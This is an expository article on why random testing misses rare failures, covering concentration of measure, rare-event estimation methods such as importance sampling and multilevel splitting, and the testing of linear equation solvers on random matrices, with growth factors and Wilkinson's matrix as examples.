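# Random test inputs and rare failures: concentration of measure and the evaluation of neural networks

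## Why random inputs miss rare failures

Random testing estimates how reliable a system is by running it on randomly drawn inputs and counting how often it fails. Engineers use it on compilers, file systems and driving software, and AI developers use it on image classifiers and language models. Testers do not need a theory of how the system works inside, and they know the margin of error of the resulting count.

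A system that fails on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass a test of a million random inputs. Failures can be even harder to find when inputs have many independent parts. Such inputs resemble one another in most of the respects a tester might measure, so a random test may not include any of the unusual inputs on which a system fails. Numerical analysts encountered this problem when they tested linear equation solvers on random matrices. Evaluators now face it with neural networks, whose inputs often have thousands or millions of parts.

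### What a count of failures can establish

The *input distribution* is the probability distribution from which the tester draws test inputs, and it may differ from the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The *failure region* is the set of inputs on which the system fails. The *failure rate*, $p$, is the probability that an input drawn from a given input distribution lies in the failure region. Changing the input distribution can therefore change $p$ even though the system and its failure region stay the same.

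*Random sampling*, also known as naive Monte Carlo, means drawing $n$ independent inputs and taking the fraction that fail as the estimate of $p$. One draw misses the failure region with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ draws}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A million random draws have a 63% chance of hitting a failure region with probability $p = 10^{-6}$. The chance is only 0.1% if $p = 10^{-9}$.

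If $n$ random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate $p$ at which such a result would occur 5% of the time. It solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and for large $n$ it is close to $\ln 20 / n$, or about $3/n$. This approximation is known as the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure therefore only put the rate below about 0.3%, which is compatible with 3,000 failures in a million further inputs from the same distribution. The standard textbook formula for a confidence interval doesn't help, because it returns the interval from 0 to 0 when the tester observes no failures, as Rubino and Tuffin (2009) point out in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*. That interval suggests certainty only because the test provided no data on failures.

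Measuring $p$ takes far more draws than bounding it. Each draw counts as 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ draws has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability of $p = 10^{-9}$ with a relative error of 10% takes about $10^{11}$ draws. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so the tester needs about a hundred failures, and each takes a billion draws on average. Being 95% confident of landing within 10% takes about four times as many draws under the usual normal approximation. Ridder and Tuffin also derive a more cautious requirement from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and for the same target it comes to $2 \times 10^{12}$ draws. In both cases, the number of draws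 needed grows like $1/p$.

Smaller samples can also overestimate the failure probability. If a tester draws a million inputs when $p = 10^{-9}$ and one of them fails, the estimate is $10^{-6}$, a thousand times too high. The estimator is still correct on average, because this happens in only about one in a thousand such tests, but a tester who runs a single test sees only that test's estimate.

None of these formulas contains the dimension of the input, which is the number of values that make it up. Rubino and Tuffin treat this as the main advantage of Monte Carlo over other ways of computing averages. The trapezoidal rule, which evaluates a function on a regular grid, has an error that shrinks like $n^{-2/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so halving the error in 100 dimensions takes $2^{50}$ times as many evaluations. Random sampling takes four times as many in any dimension. Estimating a failure rate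 of 1% takes the same number of draws whether the input has ten values or ten million, so the size of the input space does not explain why random tests fail in high dimensions.

### Where dimension enters

Higher dimension makes random testing less effective through its effect on $p$. The standard setting for showing this is an input $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

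The squared length of such an input is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1 each, so it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The length itself is therefore close to $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large $d$ is. At $d = 10{,}000$, practically every draw has a length between 97 and 103. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, calls this the thin shell phenomenon. Draws almost never land near the origin, even though the normal density is highest there, because the region around it has so little volume. Two independent draws are also nearly at right angles, so almost every pair is about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart.

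Length is one instance of a general rule, *concentration of measure*: smooth functions of many independent variables take nearly the same value on almost every random input. "Smooth" here has an exact meaning. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never changes $f$ by more than $Lr$. For such a function of a standard normal input, Vershynin gives the bound

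$$P\big(|f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X)| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,t^2}{L^2}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}f(X)$ is the average value of $f$ and $c$ is a fixed positive constant that does not depend on $d$. The proof goes through isoperimetry, the study of which sets have the smallest surroundings for their size. For inputs spread uniformly over the surface of a ball of radius 1 there is a version with every constant filled in: Aubrun (2020), in *Gaussian concentration*, bounds the share of the surface on which a function with $L = 1$ strays more than $\varepsilon$ from its median by $\exp(-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this bound is 0.61 in 100 dimensions, which is close to useless, and $2 \times 10^{-22}$ in 10,000.

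A worked example makes the effect on testing concrete. Let a system fail when the mean of its $d$ standard normal inputs exceeds 0.1. The mean is itself normal, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the threshold lies $0.1\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations above the centre. The rule for failure never changes, and the failure rate collapses anyway:

| Dimension $d$ | Threshold, in standard deviations | Failure rate $p$ | Average draws per failure |
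|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.0013 | 740 |
| 2,500 | 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.5 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |

A tester finds the failure within a handful of random draws at $d = 100$, but at $d = 10{,}000$ the failure rate is about $10^{-23}$, so random sampling has practically no chance of finding it.

Relative to their length, however, typical inputs are as close to failure at $d = 10{,}000$ as at $d = 100$. At $d = 10{,}000$, a typical input has a mean near 0 and a length of about 100. Adding slightly more than 0.1 to every coordinate makes the system fail. This change has a length of about 10, and the altered input has a length of about 100.5, so it still lies in or very near the shell that contains most random inputs. At $d = 100$, the same step has a length of about 1 and the input a length of about 10. The distance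 to failure is about a tenth of the input's length in both cases, but the probability of failure differs by more than 22 orders of magnitude.

Many failure rates do not depend on dimension. For example, a system that fails when its *first* coordinate exceeds 1 fails 16% of the time whether it has ten inputs or ten million. The failure rate depends on how far the threshold lies from the typical value of the quantity that triggers the failure, relative to that quantity's spread. Averaging over many independent coordinates shrinks the spread. A neural network's output may also change steeply over short distances, and then $L$ is large and the bound rules out very little. The coordinates must also be independent or nearly so, unlike the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence.

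When the conditions do hold, a system tends to fail on either almost every input or almost none. If the threshold in the example moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the system fails on practically every input at $d = 10{,}000$. Vershynin compares this to the zero-one laws of probability theory, under which events that depend on many random variables tend to have a probability of either zero or one. If failure is almost certain, the first draw reveals it, but random tests will usually find no failures when the probability is close to zero.

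### A queue that never fills

The same effect occurs in software testing, even when the inputs aren't Gaussian. In *The Central Limit Theorem Makes Random Testing Hard*, the computer scientist John Regehr considers a bounded queue, a data structure that holds at most a fixed number of elements. The queue has a bug that appears only when a program adds an element to a full queue. The obvious random test is a long sequence of operations, each with a 50% chance of adding an element and a 50% chance of removing one, so the number of elements follows a random walk. Regehr reports that a test case of 10,000 operations has about a 90% chance of triggering the bug if the queue holds 64 elements, 50% if it holds 128, and only a few percent if it holds 256.

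These numbers make sense because a random walk of 10,000 fair steps typically ends about 100 steps from where it began. A test case will therefore often fill a queue of 64 elements but rarely one of 256. For a queue of 256, the tester can compensate by running more test cases, since at 3% per case, a hundred cases find the bug with probability 95%. But filling a queue of 1,024 elements requires a deviation of about ten standard deviations. The chance per test case is below $10^{-22}$, so no feasible number of test cases is likely to find the bug.

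Regehr's second example is a function that takes two 64-bit numbers and needs special handling when they are equal. Some readers of an earlier post had submitted code that missed this case. Two random 64-bit numbers differ in about 32 bits, with a standard deviation of 4, and are equal with probability $2^{-64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$. Regehr suspects that larger systems are full of such cases. For example, a file-system test that opens and closes files equally often will hardly ever reach the maximum number of open files.

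A commenter named Gasche objected that the central limit theorem does not explain why random tests miss rare failures. The theorem concerns sums and averages of random variables, and Gasche could not see what the "sum" was supposed to be in software testing generally. Gasche instead attributed the misses to very localized discontinuities in software. A program may behave perfectly on an input extremely close to the fatal one, whereas a physical system would usually show at least a small deviation. Regehr defended the random walk as a true case of the theorem but conceded, in an update, that the theorem applies "a lot more narrowly" than the post had made it sound. Regehr still maintained that important properties of random test cases cluster around a centre.

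The concession also seems right because the central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution, whereas testers of rare failures care about the *tail*, meaning the values that occur with very small probability. Vershynin notes that the error of the normal approximation can be as large as order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a sum of $N$ terms, which is far larger than the tail probabilities that matter here. In the 64-bit example, the normal curve overstates the chance of equality by a factor of more than ten thousand. Concentration bounds such as the one above work better because they hold in the tail and for finite $N$.

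Regehr discusses several remedies. Running more tests is the wrong one when the probability falls this quickly. Shrinking the system works very well, since a queue of 4 elements fills often and two random 8-bit numbers match once in 256 draws on average. But the tester must then modify the software and know which limits to shrink. The tester can also change the distribution of the inputs. If the test adds elements 75% of the time and removes them 25% of the time, a queue of 256 fills after roughly 500 operations. If the tester makes the second 64-bit number by flipping a random number of bits in the first, every number of differing bits becomes equally likely, including zero. However, biasing the tests towards one bug makes others harder to find. For example, a test that mostly adds elements will rarely try to remove one from an empty queue. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing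 a new bias at random for each test case, although when Regehr's group randomised every parameter of their test generator this way, it "did not work well at all".

The best argument against writing off random tests altogether is the record of Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used it for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on valid input and also silently produced wrong code. This success took a great deal of work on the input distribution. In *Probabilities in Random Testing*, Regehr describes repeatedly thinking about where the system's logic is weak, adjusting the probabilities, and looking at many of the generated tests. The bug count therefore reflects a carefully shaped distribution and doesn't measure how often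 an ordinary programmer would run into any of the bugs.

### Making failures common and correcting the count

Reshaping the distribution finds failures and spoils the estimate of their rate, since $p$ was defined under the original distribution. *Importance sampling* repairs the estimate. The tester draws from a distribution $\nu$ under which failures are common, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution $\mu$ to its probability under $\nu$:

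$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[X_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{\mu(X_i)}{\nu(X_i)}, \qquad X_i \sim \nu.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average is correct for any $\nu$ that gives some probability to every failing input that $\mu$ can produce.

In the worked example with $d = 10{,}000$, if $\nu$ shifts the mean of every coordinate from 0 to 0.1, about half the draws fail. A failing draw right at the threshold has a weight of $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and draws further out have less. The average over all draws is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$. Based on the variance, about 1,200 draws are enough for a relative error of 10%, while random sampling would need about $10^{25}$.

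That example is artificial, because the tester knew exactly where the failures were and how to move towards them. Rubino and Tuffin show that a perfect $\nu$, with zero variance, always exists for a failure probability, but constructing it requires already knowing $p$. A poor $\nu$ can give an estimate with infinite variance. In their example, a component's lifetime follows an exponential distribution, and the tester estimates the chance that it outlasts some given time. The variance is infinite if the tester samples from an exponential distribution with more than twice the true rate. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) likewise warns that plausible-looking importance samplers can do much worse than ordinary Monte Carlo.

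Regehr's queue is a good example of this. The 75/25 test is excellent for finding the overflow bug but useless for measuring its rate. To turn the test into an importance sampler, the tester multiplies the run's weight by 2/3 for every addition and by 2 for every removal until the queue overflows. A typical run fills a queue of 256 after about 384 additions and 128 removals, which gives a weight of about $10^{-29}$. The true chance of overflow is a few percent. Nearly all of that probability comes from sequences that fill the queue slowly and unevenly, which the biased test almost never generates, so in practice the tester's estimate would be far too low.

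High dimension makes the problem worse because the weight is a product with one factor for each coordinate. If the tester shifts 10,000 normal coordinates by 0.1 each and none of them affects the failure, the shift multiplies the average squared weight, which determines the variance, by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reject importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with dimension.

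They turn instead to *multilevel splitting*, which goes back to Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris in 1951. It requires a score $s(x)$ that measures how close the system comes to failing on input $x$, with failure at $s(x) \ge 0$. The tester sets a rising series of thresholds $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

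In the adaptive version that Webb and colleagues use, the tester starts with ordinary random inputs and sets the first threshold so that a chosen fraction, such as the top tenth, scores above it. The tester discards the rest and copies the survivors until the sample is back to full size. The copies then spread out through a series of small random steps, under a rule that rejects any step below the threshold and otherwise preserves the original distribution. The tester then sets the next threshold from the new sample and repeats the process. In the worked example at $d = 10{,}000$, the score is the mean minus 0.1. If the top tenth is kept each round, the first three thresholds correspond to means of about 0.0128, 0.0233 and 0.0309, and the sample reaches means of 0.1 after about 23 rounds. In the ideal case, with independent inputs in every round, 20,000 inputs per round would measure $p$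 to within about 10%.

The random steps require additional runs of the system. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) estimates that one splitting scheme takes about $t\,n\log(n)\log(1/p)$ runs, where $n$ is the sample size and $t$ the number of steps per copy. That is many more than the $n$ runs of naive Monte Carlo with the same sample size. But the number of runs for splitting grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, while naive Monte Carlo needs an $n$ of order $1/p$ to observe any failures, so splitting needs far fewer runs when failures are rare enough.

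Splitting needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to the failure. Gasche's localized discontinuities are the bad case for it, because inputs next to the bug look no worse than any others. For the two 64-bit numbers, the count of matching bits would be a good score, but a tester who thought of using it would already suspect the bug.

### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

Whether a system fails on any input and how often it fails are different questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. In an overview of safety validation for systems whose inner workings the tester cannot see, the Stanford AI Lab separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

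The worked example shows how much these three can differ. An input with every coordinate at 0.2 fails, which shows that failures exist. The most likely failure, meaning the one with the highest probability density, has every coordinate just above 0.1. At $d = 10{,}000$ its length is about 10, so it lies far inside the thin shell, whereas any failing inputs found by random sampling would have lengths around 100. The probability of failure is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$, which neither of the first two answers indicates.

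*Adversarial search*, in which a person or an optimisation procedure chooses inputs to make the system fail, can prove that a failure exists, however rare, by finding one. A search that finds none proves much less, since a better search might have found one. *Structured search* uses a score to steer sampling towards failures and records quantities, such as importance sampling weights or multilevel splitting fractions, from which the tester can often recover the failure rate. In the method of Webb and colleagues, a failing input is also proof that a failure exists. If the running estimate drops below a preset floor, however, the procedure stops and returns zero, which is a statistical judgement and not proof that there are no failures.

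The failure rate matters more than the existence of a failure when the environment supplies the inputs. Webb and colleagues consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly misclassify something, so the manufacturer learns very little from a proof that a failure exists, and the decision to deploy depends on the failure rate. But if an attacker is free to choose the input, the existence of a failure matters more, and a failure rate of $10^{-23}$ under random inputs offers no protection.

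A failure rate holds only for a particular input distribution, even when there is no attacker. If the system in the worked example received 10,000 independent standard normal values each time, it could process a billion inputs a second for a century with about one chance in 40,000 of ever failing. But if the values came from 10,000 sensors, and a fault in their shared power supply raised every reading by 0.1, the system would fail on half of all inputs.

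## Random matrices as tests of linear equation solvers

A linear equation solver takes a square matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ and returns the vector $x$ for which $Ax = b$. In 1946, John von Neumann and colleagues wanted to know how accurately a computer could solve a large system, which to them meant 100 equations. *Random matrix theory* (Edelman and Rao, 2005) credits them as the first to assume test matrices filled with independent normal random numbers. Developers of numerical software still usually test with these *Gaussian matrices* or similar ones. For example, the HPL benchmark for supercomputers fills its matrix with uniform random numbers between −1/2 and 1/2.

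In *Eigenvalue Roulette and Random Test Matrices*, Edelman accepts that random matrices take no effort to generate and may well catch programming errors. But he argues that they are "very special matrices", which become more predictable as they get larger, and that it is a mistake to think of a random matrix as typical, or as "any old matrix".

The 2-norm of an $n \times n$ Gaussian matrix, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is very close to $2\sqrt{n}$, or about 63 at $n = 1{,}000$. The norm is a Lipschitz function of the $n^2$ entries with constant 1, so it concentrates for the same reason that random vectors lie in a thin shell. If the tester sorts and plots the singular values, which are the stretching factors along $n$ perpendicular directions, they form nearly the same curve every time. The number of real eigenvalues is also predictable on average, at about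 $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. In an experiment Edelman reports, 64 matrices with $n = 900$ had an average of 24.5 real eigenvalues, while the exact theory gives 24.427.

The probability that all $n$ eigenvalues of an $n \times n$ Gaussian matrix are real is $2^{-n(n-1)/4}$, which is 1 in 16,384 for $n = 8$ and less than $10^{-184}$ for $n = 50$. Real symmetric matrices, which are very common in applications, have only real eigenvalues. Someone who tests an eigenvalue program only on $50 \times 50$ Gaussian matrices will almost certainly never test it on a matrix with this property.

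Edelman and Rao repeat the warning and advise testers of software libraries to include a carefully chosen range of matrices. They add that how useful random matrices are depends on what the tester wants to check. For linear equation solvers, for example, Gaussian matrices readily reveal failures in one version of the standard algorithm but almost never in the other.

### Elimination, pivoting and growth

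Gaussian elimination subtracts multiples of one equation from those below it to remove one unknown at a time. The last equation then contains a single unknown, and the solver works backwards to find the others. Rounding can ruin this process even for two equations:

$$0.0001x + y = 1, \qquad x + y = 2.$$

Both unknowns are very close to 1. Subtracting 10,000 times the first equation from the second gives $-9{,}999y = -9{,}998$. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds this to $-10{,}000y = -10{,}000$, so $y = 1$, and the first equation then gives $x = 0$. The rounding discards the numbers from the original second equation because they are too small to change 10,000 at three significant digits.

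Swapping the two equations fixes the problem. The solver now subtracts 0.0001 times $x + y = 2$ from the other equation, which leaves $0.9999y = 0.9998$. This rounds to $y = 1$, so $x = 1$.

*Partial pivoting* makes such a swap whenever needed. At each step, the solver finds the entry with the largest absolute value on or below the diagonal in the current column and moves its row up to the diagonal. The solver divides by this entry, the *pivot*, to get the multiplier for each row below, which is the multiple of the pivot's row to subtract from it. No multiplier can then exceed 1 in absolute value. MATLAB, Julia and Python's NumPy all use this method by default for general matrices.

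The *growth factor* measures how large the numbers become along the way:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_{i,j,k} |a^{(k)}_{ij}|}{\max_{i,j} |a_{ij}|},$$

where $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ are the entries of the matrix after $k$ steps. In the example, $\rho$ is about 10,000 without the swap and 1 with it.

In 1961, James Wilkinson showed how the growth factor limits the effect of rounding. The computed solution $\hat{x}$ exactly solves a slightly different system, $(A + \delta A)\hat{x} = b$. Driscoll and Maki (2007), in *Searching for Rare Growth Factors Using Multicanonical Monte Carlo Methods*, give the bound as

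$$\|\delta A\|_\infty \le 3n^3 u \rho \, \|A\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values along any row, and $u$ is the rounding unit, about $10^{-16}$ in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. The effect of $\delta A$ on the solution depends on the *condition number* $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest singular value of $A$ to the smallest. The relative error is therefore at most a product of four terms, as Spielman and Yu (2026), in *Large Growth Happens*, explain: the machine precision, a polynomial in $n$, a condition number and the growth factor. The first three are essentially unavoidable for any algorithm, but the growth factor depends on how the solver eliminates. A tester who sees a large error should therefore check $\kappa$ before blaming the solver.

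### Wilkinson's matrix

Under partial pivoting, each step adds at most one times the pivot row to any other row, so the largest entry can at most double. After $n-1$ steps the growth factor is at most $2^{n-1}$. Wilkinson found a matrix that reaches this limit for every $n$. It has 1s on the diagonal and in the last column, −1s everywhere below the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. For $n = 4$, the last column starts as four 1s, and the three steps of elimination give:

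$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&2\\0&-1&1&2\\0&-1&-1&2\end{bmatrix} \to \begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&2\\0&0&1&4\\0&0&-1&4\end{bmatrix} \to \begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&2\\0&0&1&4\\0&0&0&8\end{bmatrix}$$

The diagonal entry always ties for the largest in its column, so the solver never swaps rows. At each step it adds the pivot row to every row below, which doubles the remaining entries in the last column.

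Driscoll and Maki open their paper with this matrix at $n = 60$. They chose a random $x$, computed $b = Ax$, and solved for $x$ in MATLAB. The relative error was 0.34, even though the data were accurate to 16 digits. The condition number is only 26.8, which would explain losing about one digit. But the growth factor is $2^{59}$, or about $6 \times 10^{17}$, so the error bound allows a $\delta A$ far larger than $A$ itself.

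Elimination introduces no rounding errors into the triangular matrix here, because every step involves only integers. The solver loses accuracy later, when it uses this matrix. The 59th equation of the triangular system is $x_{59} + 2^{58}x_{60} = z_{59}$, where $z_{59}$ comes from $b$. Double-precision numbers just above $2^{58}$ are 64 apart, so if both unknowns are around 1, rounding $z_{59}$ erases the value of $x_{59}$.

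For $n = 100$, Urschel (2025) reports an even worse result in *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, a relative error of 1.86. An answer of all zeros would have been closer, with a relative error of 1. The matrix has a condition number of 44.8, and the software gives no warning.

This failure is easy to remove. In *Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting*, Moler swaps the first two rows at $n = 53$, and the last entry of the triangular matrix falls from $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ to 2. Adding a standard normal random number to every entry also removes the failure. These results might suggest that the matrices that fail are isolated points, which random sampling would hit with probability zero.

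But a slightly different matrix shows that the region has some volume. *Instability of Gaussian elimination is exponentially rare (proof of partial result)* (Trefethen, 2026) replaces each −1 with −0.9, which removes the ties. The last column then grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step, reaching about $5 \times 10^{13}$ at $n = 50$. The solver loses about 12 of its 16 digits, and still does if every entry changes by around $10^{-14}$. A Gaussian matrix therefore has a tiny but nonzero chance of landing near this one.

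Random tests gave little sign of the problem. In the late 1970s, Moler and J. T. Goodman tried several distributions of random matrices with $n$ between 10 and 50 while developing the LINPACK library. The largest growth factor they found was 23, for a matrix of zeros and ones with $n = 40$, compared with a worst case of $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion, at that size.

### Gaussian matrices expose elimination without pivoting

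The same kind of test works well on a solver that never swaps rows. Urschel (2026), in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices*, proves that for Gaussian matrices without pivoting, the growth factor is typically of order $n^{3/2}$, and that

$$P\!\left(\frac{\rho}{n^{3/2}} \le x\right) \to \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{3\sqrt{\pi}\,x}\right) \approx e^{-0.376/x}$$

as $n$ grows. Urschel's definition of growth also counts the multipliers, but these are usually of a smaller order and don't affect the limit.

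About 4 Gaussian matrices in 1,000 therefore have a growth factor above $100n^{3/2}$. At $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 3 million, enough for the solver to lose around six digits of accuracy. A tester who draws 1,000 Gaussian matrices of this size has about a 98% chance of finding at least one with growth this large. Under partial pivoting, growth much above $\sqrt{n}$, or about 32, is extremely rare on the same matrices. Urschel also drew a million Gaussian matrices with $n = 64$ and eliminated without pivoting. The observed distribution function differed from the limit by at most 0.0028.

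Large growth is common without pivoting because the solver sometimes divides by a number close to zero. After $k$ steps, the next row of the triangular matrix is a combination of the first $k+1$ rows of $A$. The coefficients form a vector orthogonal to the first $k$ columns of those rows, scaled so that its last coefficient is 1. For a Gaussian matrix, this vector's direction is uniformly random, so the vector has length one divided by the absolute value of the last coordinate of a random unit vector.

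For small $\varepsilon$, that coordinate lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero with probability proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. The length therefore exceeds a large value $t$ with probability proportional to $\sqrt{k}/t$. Adding these probabilities over all the steps gives a total proportional to $n^{3/2}/t$. The tail falls so slowly that the average growth factor is infinite.

The condition number $\kappa$ of a Gaussian matrix also has a heavy tail and an infinite average. In 1947, von Neumann and Herman Goldstine wrote that $\kappa$ would be below $10n$ with probability close to 1. Edelman and Rao give the true probability as about 0.80, so $\kappa$ exceeds $10n$ for about one Gaussian matrix in five. By comparison, Urschel's limit implies that the growth factor without pivoting exceeds $10n^{3/2}$ in about 4% of cases. However, a large condition number makes the system hard for every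 solver, while partial pivoting almost always removes large growth.

These heavy tails are compatible with Edelman's warning because concentration applies to particular quantities. The largest singular value is close to $2\sqrt{n}$ on almost every draw. The smallest is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and varies little in absolute terms, but it can easily be ten times smaller than usual. Dividing by it turns these small differences into large ones. Random matrices are therefore a reasonable test for faults that depend on a single number being close to zero, but less so for large growth under partial pivoting, which requires a whole series of unfavourable steps.

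### Failures in applications

In 1966, the numerical analyst William Kahan wrote that intolerable growth under partial pivoting happens only to numerical analysts "who are looking for that phenomenon", a remark that Nicholas Higham quotes in the textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. Stephen Wright and Leslie Foster later found such growth in practical problems.

Wright's 1993 paper concerns two-point boundary value problems, in which a function must satisfy a differential equation and conditions at both ends of an interval. Multiple shooting, a standard method, splits the interval into pieces, solves the equation on each piece and requires the solutions to match where the pieces meet. Each matching condition involves only neighbouring pieces, so the nonzero blocks of the matrix lie on the diagonal and just below it. The conditions at the two ends add a block in the top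 right corner.

Foster's 1994 paper concerns Volterra integral equations, in which the present value of a function depends on an integral over its past. Its example is a model of population dynamics. Replacing the integral with a weighted sum gives a matrix whose nonzero entries lie mostly in the lower part, with several extra columns at the end.

Moler explains that with certain parameters in both problems, the solver makes no swaps, and the entries in the last columns then grow exponentially. Wilkinson's matrix behaves very similarly. All these matrices are well conditioned, as *Random Matrices Generating Large Growth in LU Factorization with Pivoting* (Higham, Higham and Pranesh, 2021) points out, so the equations themselves would not cause large errors.

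A Gaussian matrix is a poor model of either application. Wright's matrices consist mostly of zeros when there are many pieces, whereas the entries of a Gaussian matrix are all nonzero with probability one. *Entry growth in Gaussian elimination* (2026) proves that growth under partial pivoting can be exponential even when each row and column has only a few nonzero entries. If each row and column has at most two, however, the growth factor is at most two once the rows are in pivoted order.

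More moderate growth also occurs in practice. *Large Growth Factors in Gaussian Elimination with Pivoting* (Higham and Higham, 1989) presents real matrices from applications whose growth factor is at least about $n/2$ whichever pivots the solver chooses.

### Random matrices with chosen structure

Random matrices are convenient for testing, and testers can still control the properties that matter. *A Test Matrix Generation Suite* (Demmel and McKenney, 1989) describes three generators for testing LAPACK, the library that many programming languages call to solve linear systems. The first fills a matrix with random numbers and lets the tester set the diagonal, the proportion of zeros, how far from the diagonal nonzero entries can appear, and the relative scale of the rows and columns. It can also produce the same matrix with its rows and columns reordered, which is useful for testing pivoting.

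The second generator controls the singular values. It places the chosen values on the diagonal of a matrix and multiplies on both sides by random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The tester can therefore choose a condition number of $10^{10}$ directly instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. The singular values can, for example, fall steadily from largest to smallest, or all but one can be equal. The third generator sets the eigenvalues.

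Higham and colleagues found large growth factors in matrices whose singular values are all 1 except for a single smaller one. In *Randsvd Matrices with Large Growth Factors* (2020), Nicholas Higham reports a growth factor of 975 for such a matrix with $n = 10{,}000$, compared with 61 for a Gaussian matrix of the same size. Both kinds of matrix are products of two random orthogonal matrices with a diagonal matrix of singular values between them, and differ only in those singular values. The singular values of a Gaussian matrix are nearly the same on every draw, so drawing more Gaussian matrices would be a hopeless way to find the other kind.

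The proof starts with the last pivot. Its reciprocal is always an entry of $A^{-1}$, whatever order the rows and columns are in. If no entry of $A$ exceeds $\alpha$ in absolute value and no entry of $A^{-1}$ exceeds $\beta$, the last pivot is at least $1/\beta$, and so

$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\beta}.$$

The inverse of an orthogonal matrix has the same entries in a different order. In a large random orthogonal matrix, these entries are typically no larger than $2\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so the growth factor is typically at least $n/(4\log n)$ under any pivoting strategy. Higham and colleagues argue that reducing one singular value usually preserves the large growth. At $n = 750$ the formula gives 28. In their example, the growth factor was 104 with partial pivoting and 43 even with *complete pivoting*, which searches all the remaining rows and columns for the largest entry.

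Demmel and McKenney's generators already offered matrices with one small singular value in 1989, and MATLAB has included them since the 1990s. Apparently nobody noticed their large growth factors until Higham and colleagues did, and only because elimination overflowed in half-precision arithmetic, where the largest number is about 60,000. A growth factor of 1,000 loses roughly three digits of accuracy at worst, which a double-precision test could easily miss. Testers were already using matrices that could reveal the problem, but they also needed to measure the growth factor.

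Developers now often test solvers on both random matrices and known bad cases. *LU factorization with panel rank revealing pivoting and its communication avoiding version* (2012) tests a new pivoting method on random matrices with $n$ up to 8,192 and on the matrices of Wilkinson, Wright and Foster. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) examines solvers that imitate double-precision arithmetic using 8-bit integers. It uses a version of Wilkinson's matrix that limits the number of −1s below the diagonal, so the tester can adjust how fast the entries grow.

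### Trefethen's reply

Random matrices may still help to explain why partial pivoting works so well in practice. Trefethen notes that people have solved trillions of systems this way, and he knows of only three reports of instability, by Wright, by Foster, and by Liu and Russell. He argues that the matrices that cause instability must occupy a very small region, because thousands of unrelated applications could hardly have avoided a larger one for half a century. Experiments on random matrices also indicate that the region is very small.

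Trefethen argues that stability on random matrices can in this sense explain the stability seen in practice, but "could never *imply*" it, because the matrices that cause instability might have arisen exceptionally often in applications.

The failures found by Wright and Foster show how this could happen. An engineer who solves the same boundary value problem every day, with parameters that cause exponential growth, will get a bad answer each time. The small number of reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the solver gives no warning and some users may never have noticed their errors. They could have checked by substituting the solution back into the equations. In Moler's example with $n = 53$, the relative discrepancy was about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ after the row swap.

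Some evidence also suggests that random matrices resemble those that arise in applications. Trefethen and Robert Schreiber observed in 1990 that, for many kinds of matrices, the entries begin to look like normally distributed random numbers after a few steps of elimination. If this happened to most matrices in practice, results for Gaussian matrices would apply much more widely. Trefethen makes no claim about how general the effect is, and it does not occur in Wilkinson's matrix, which keeps its pattern of −1s until the last step.

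## How the tail of the growth factor was measured, extrapolated and proved

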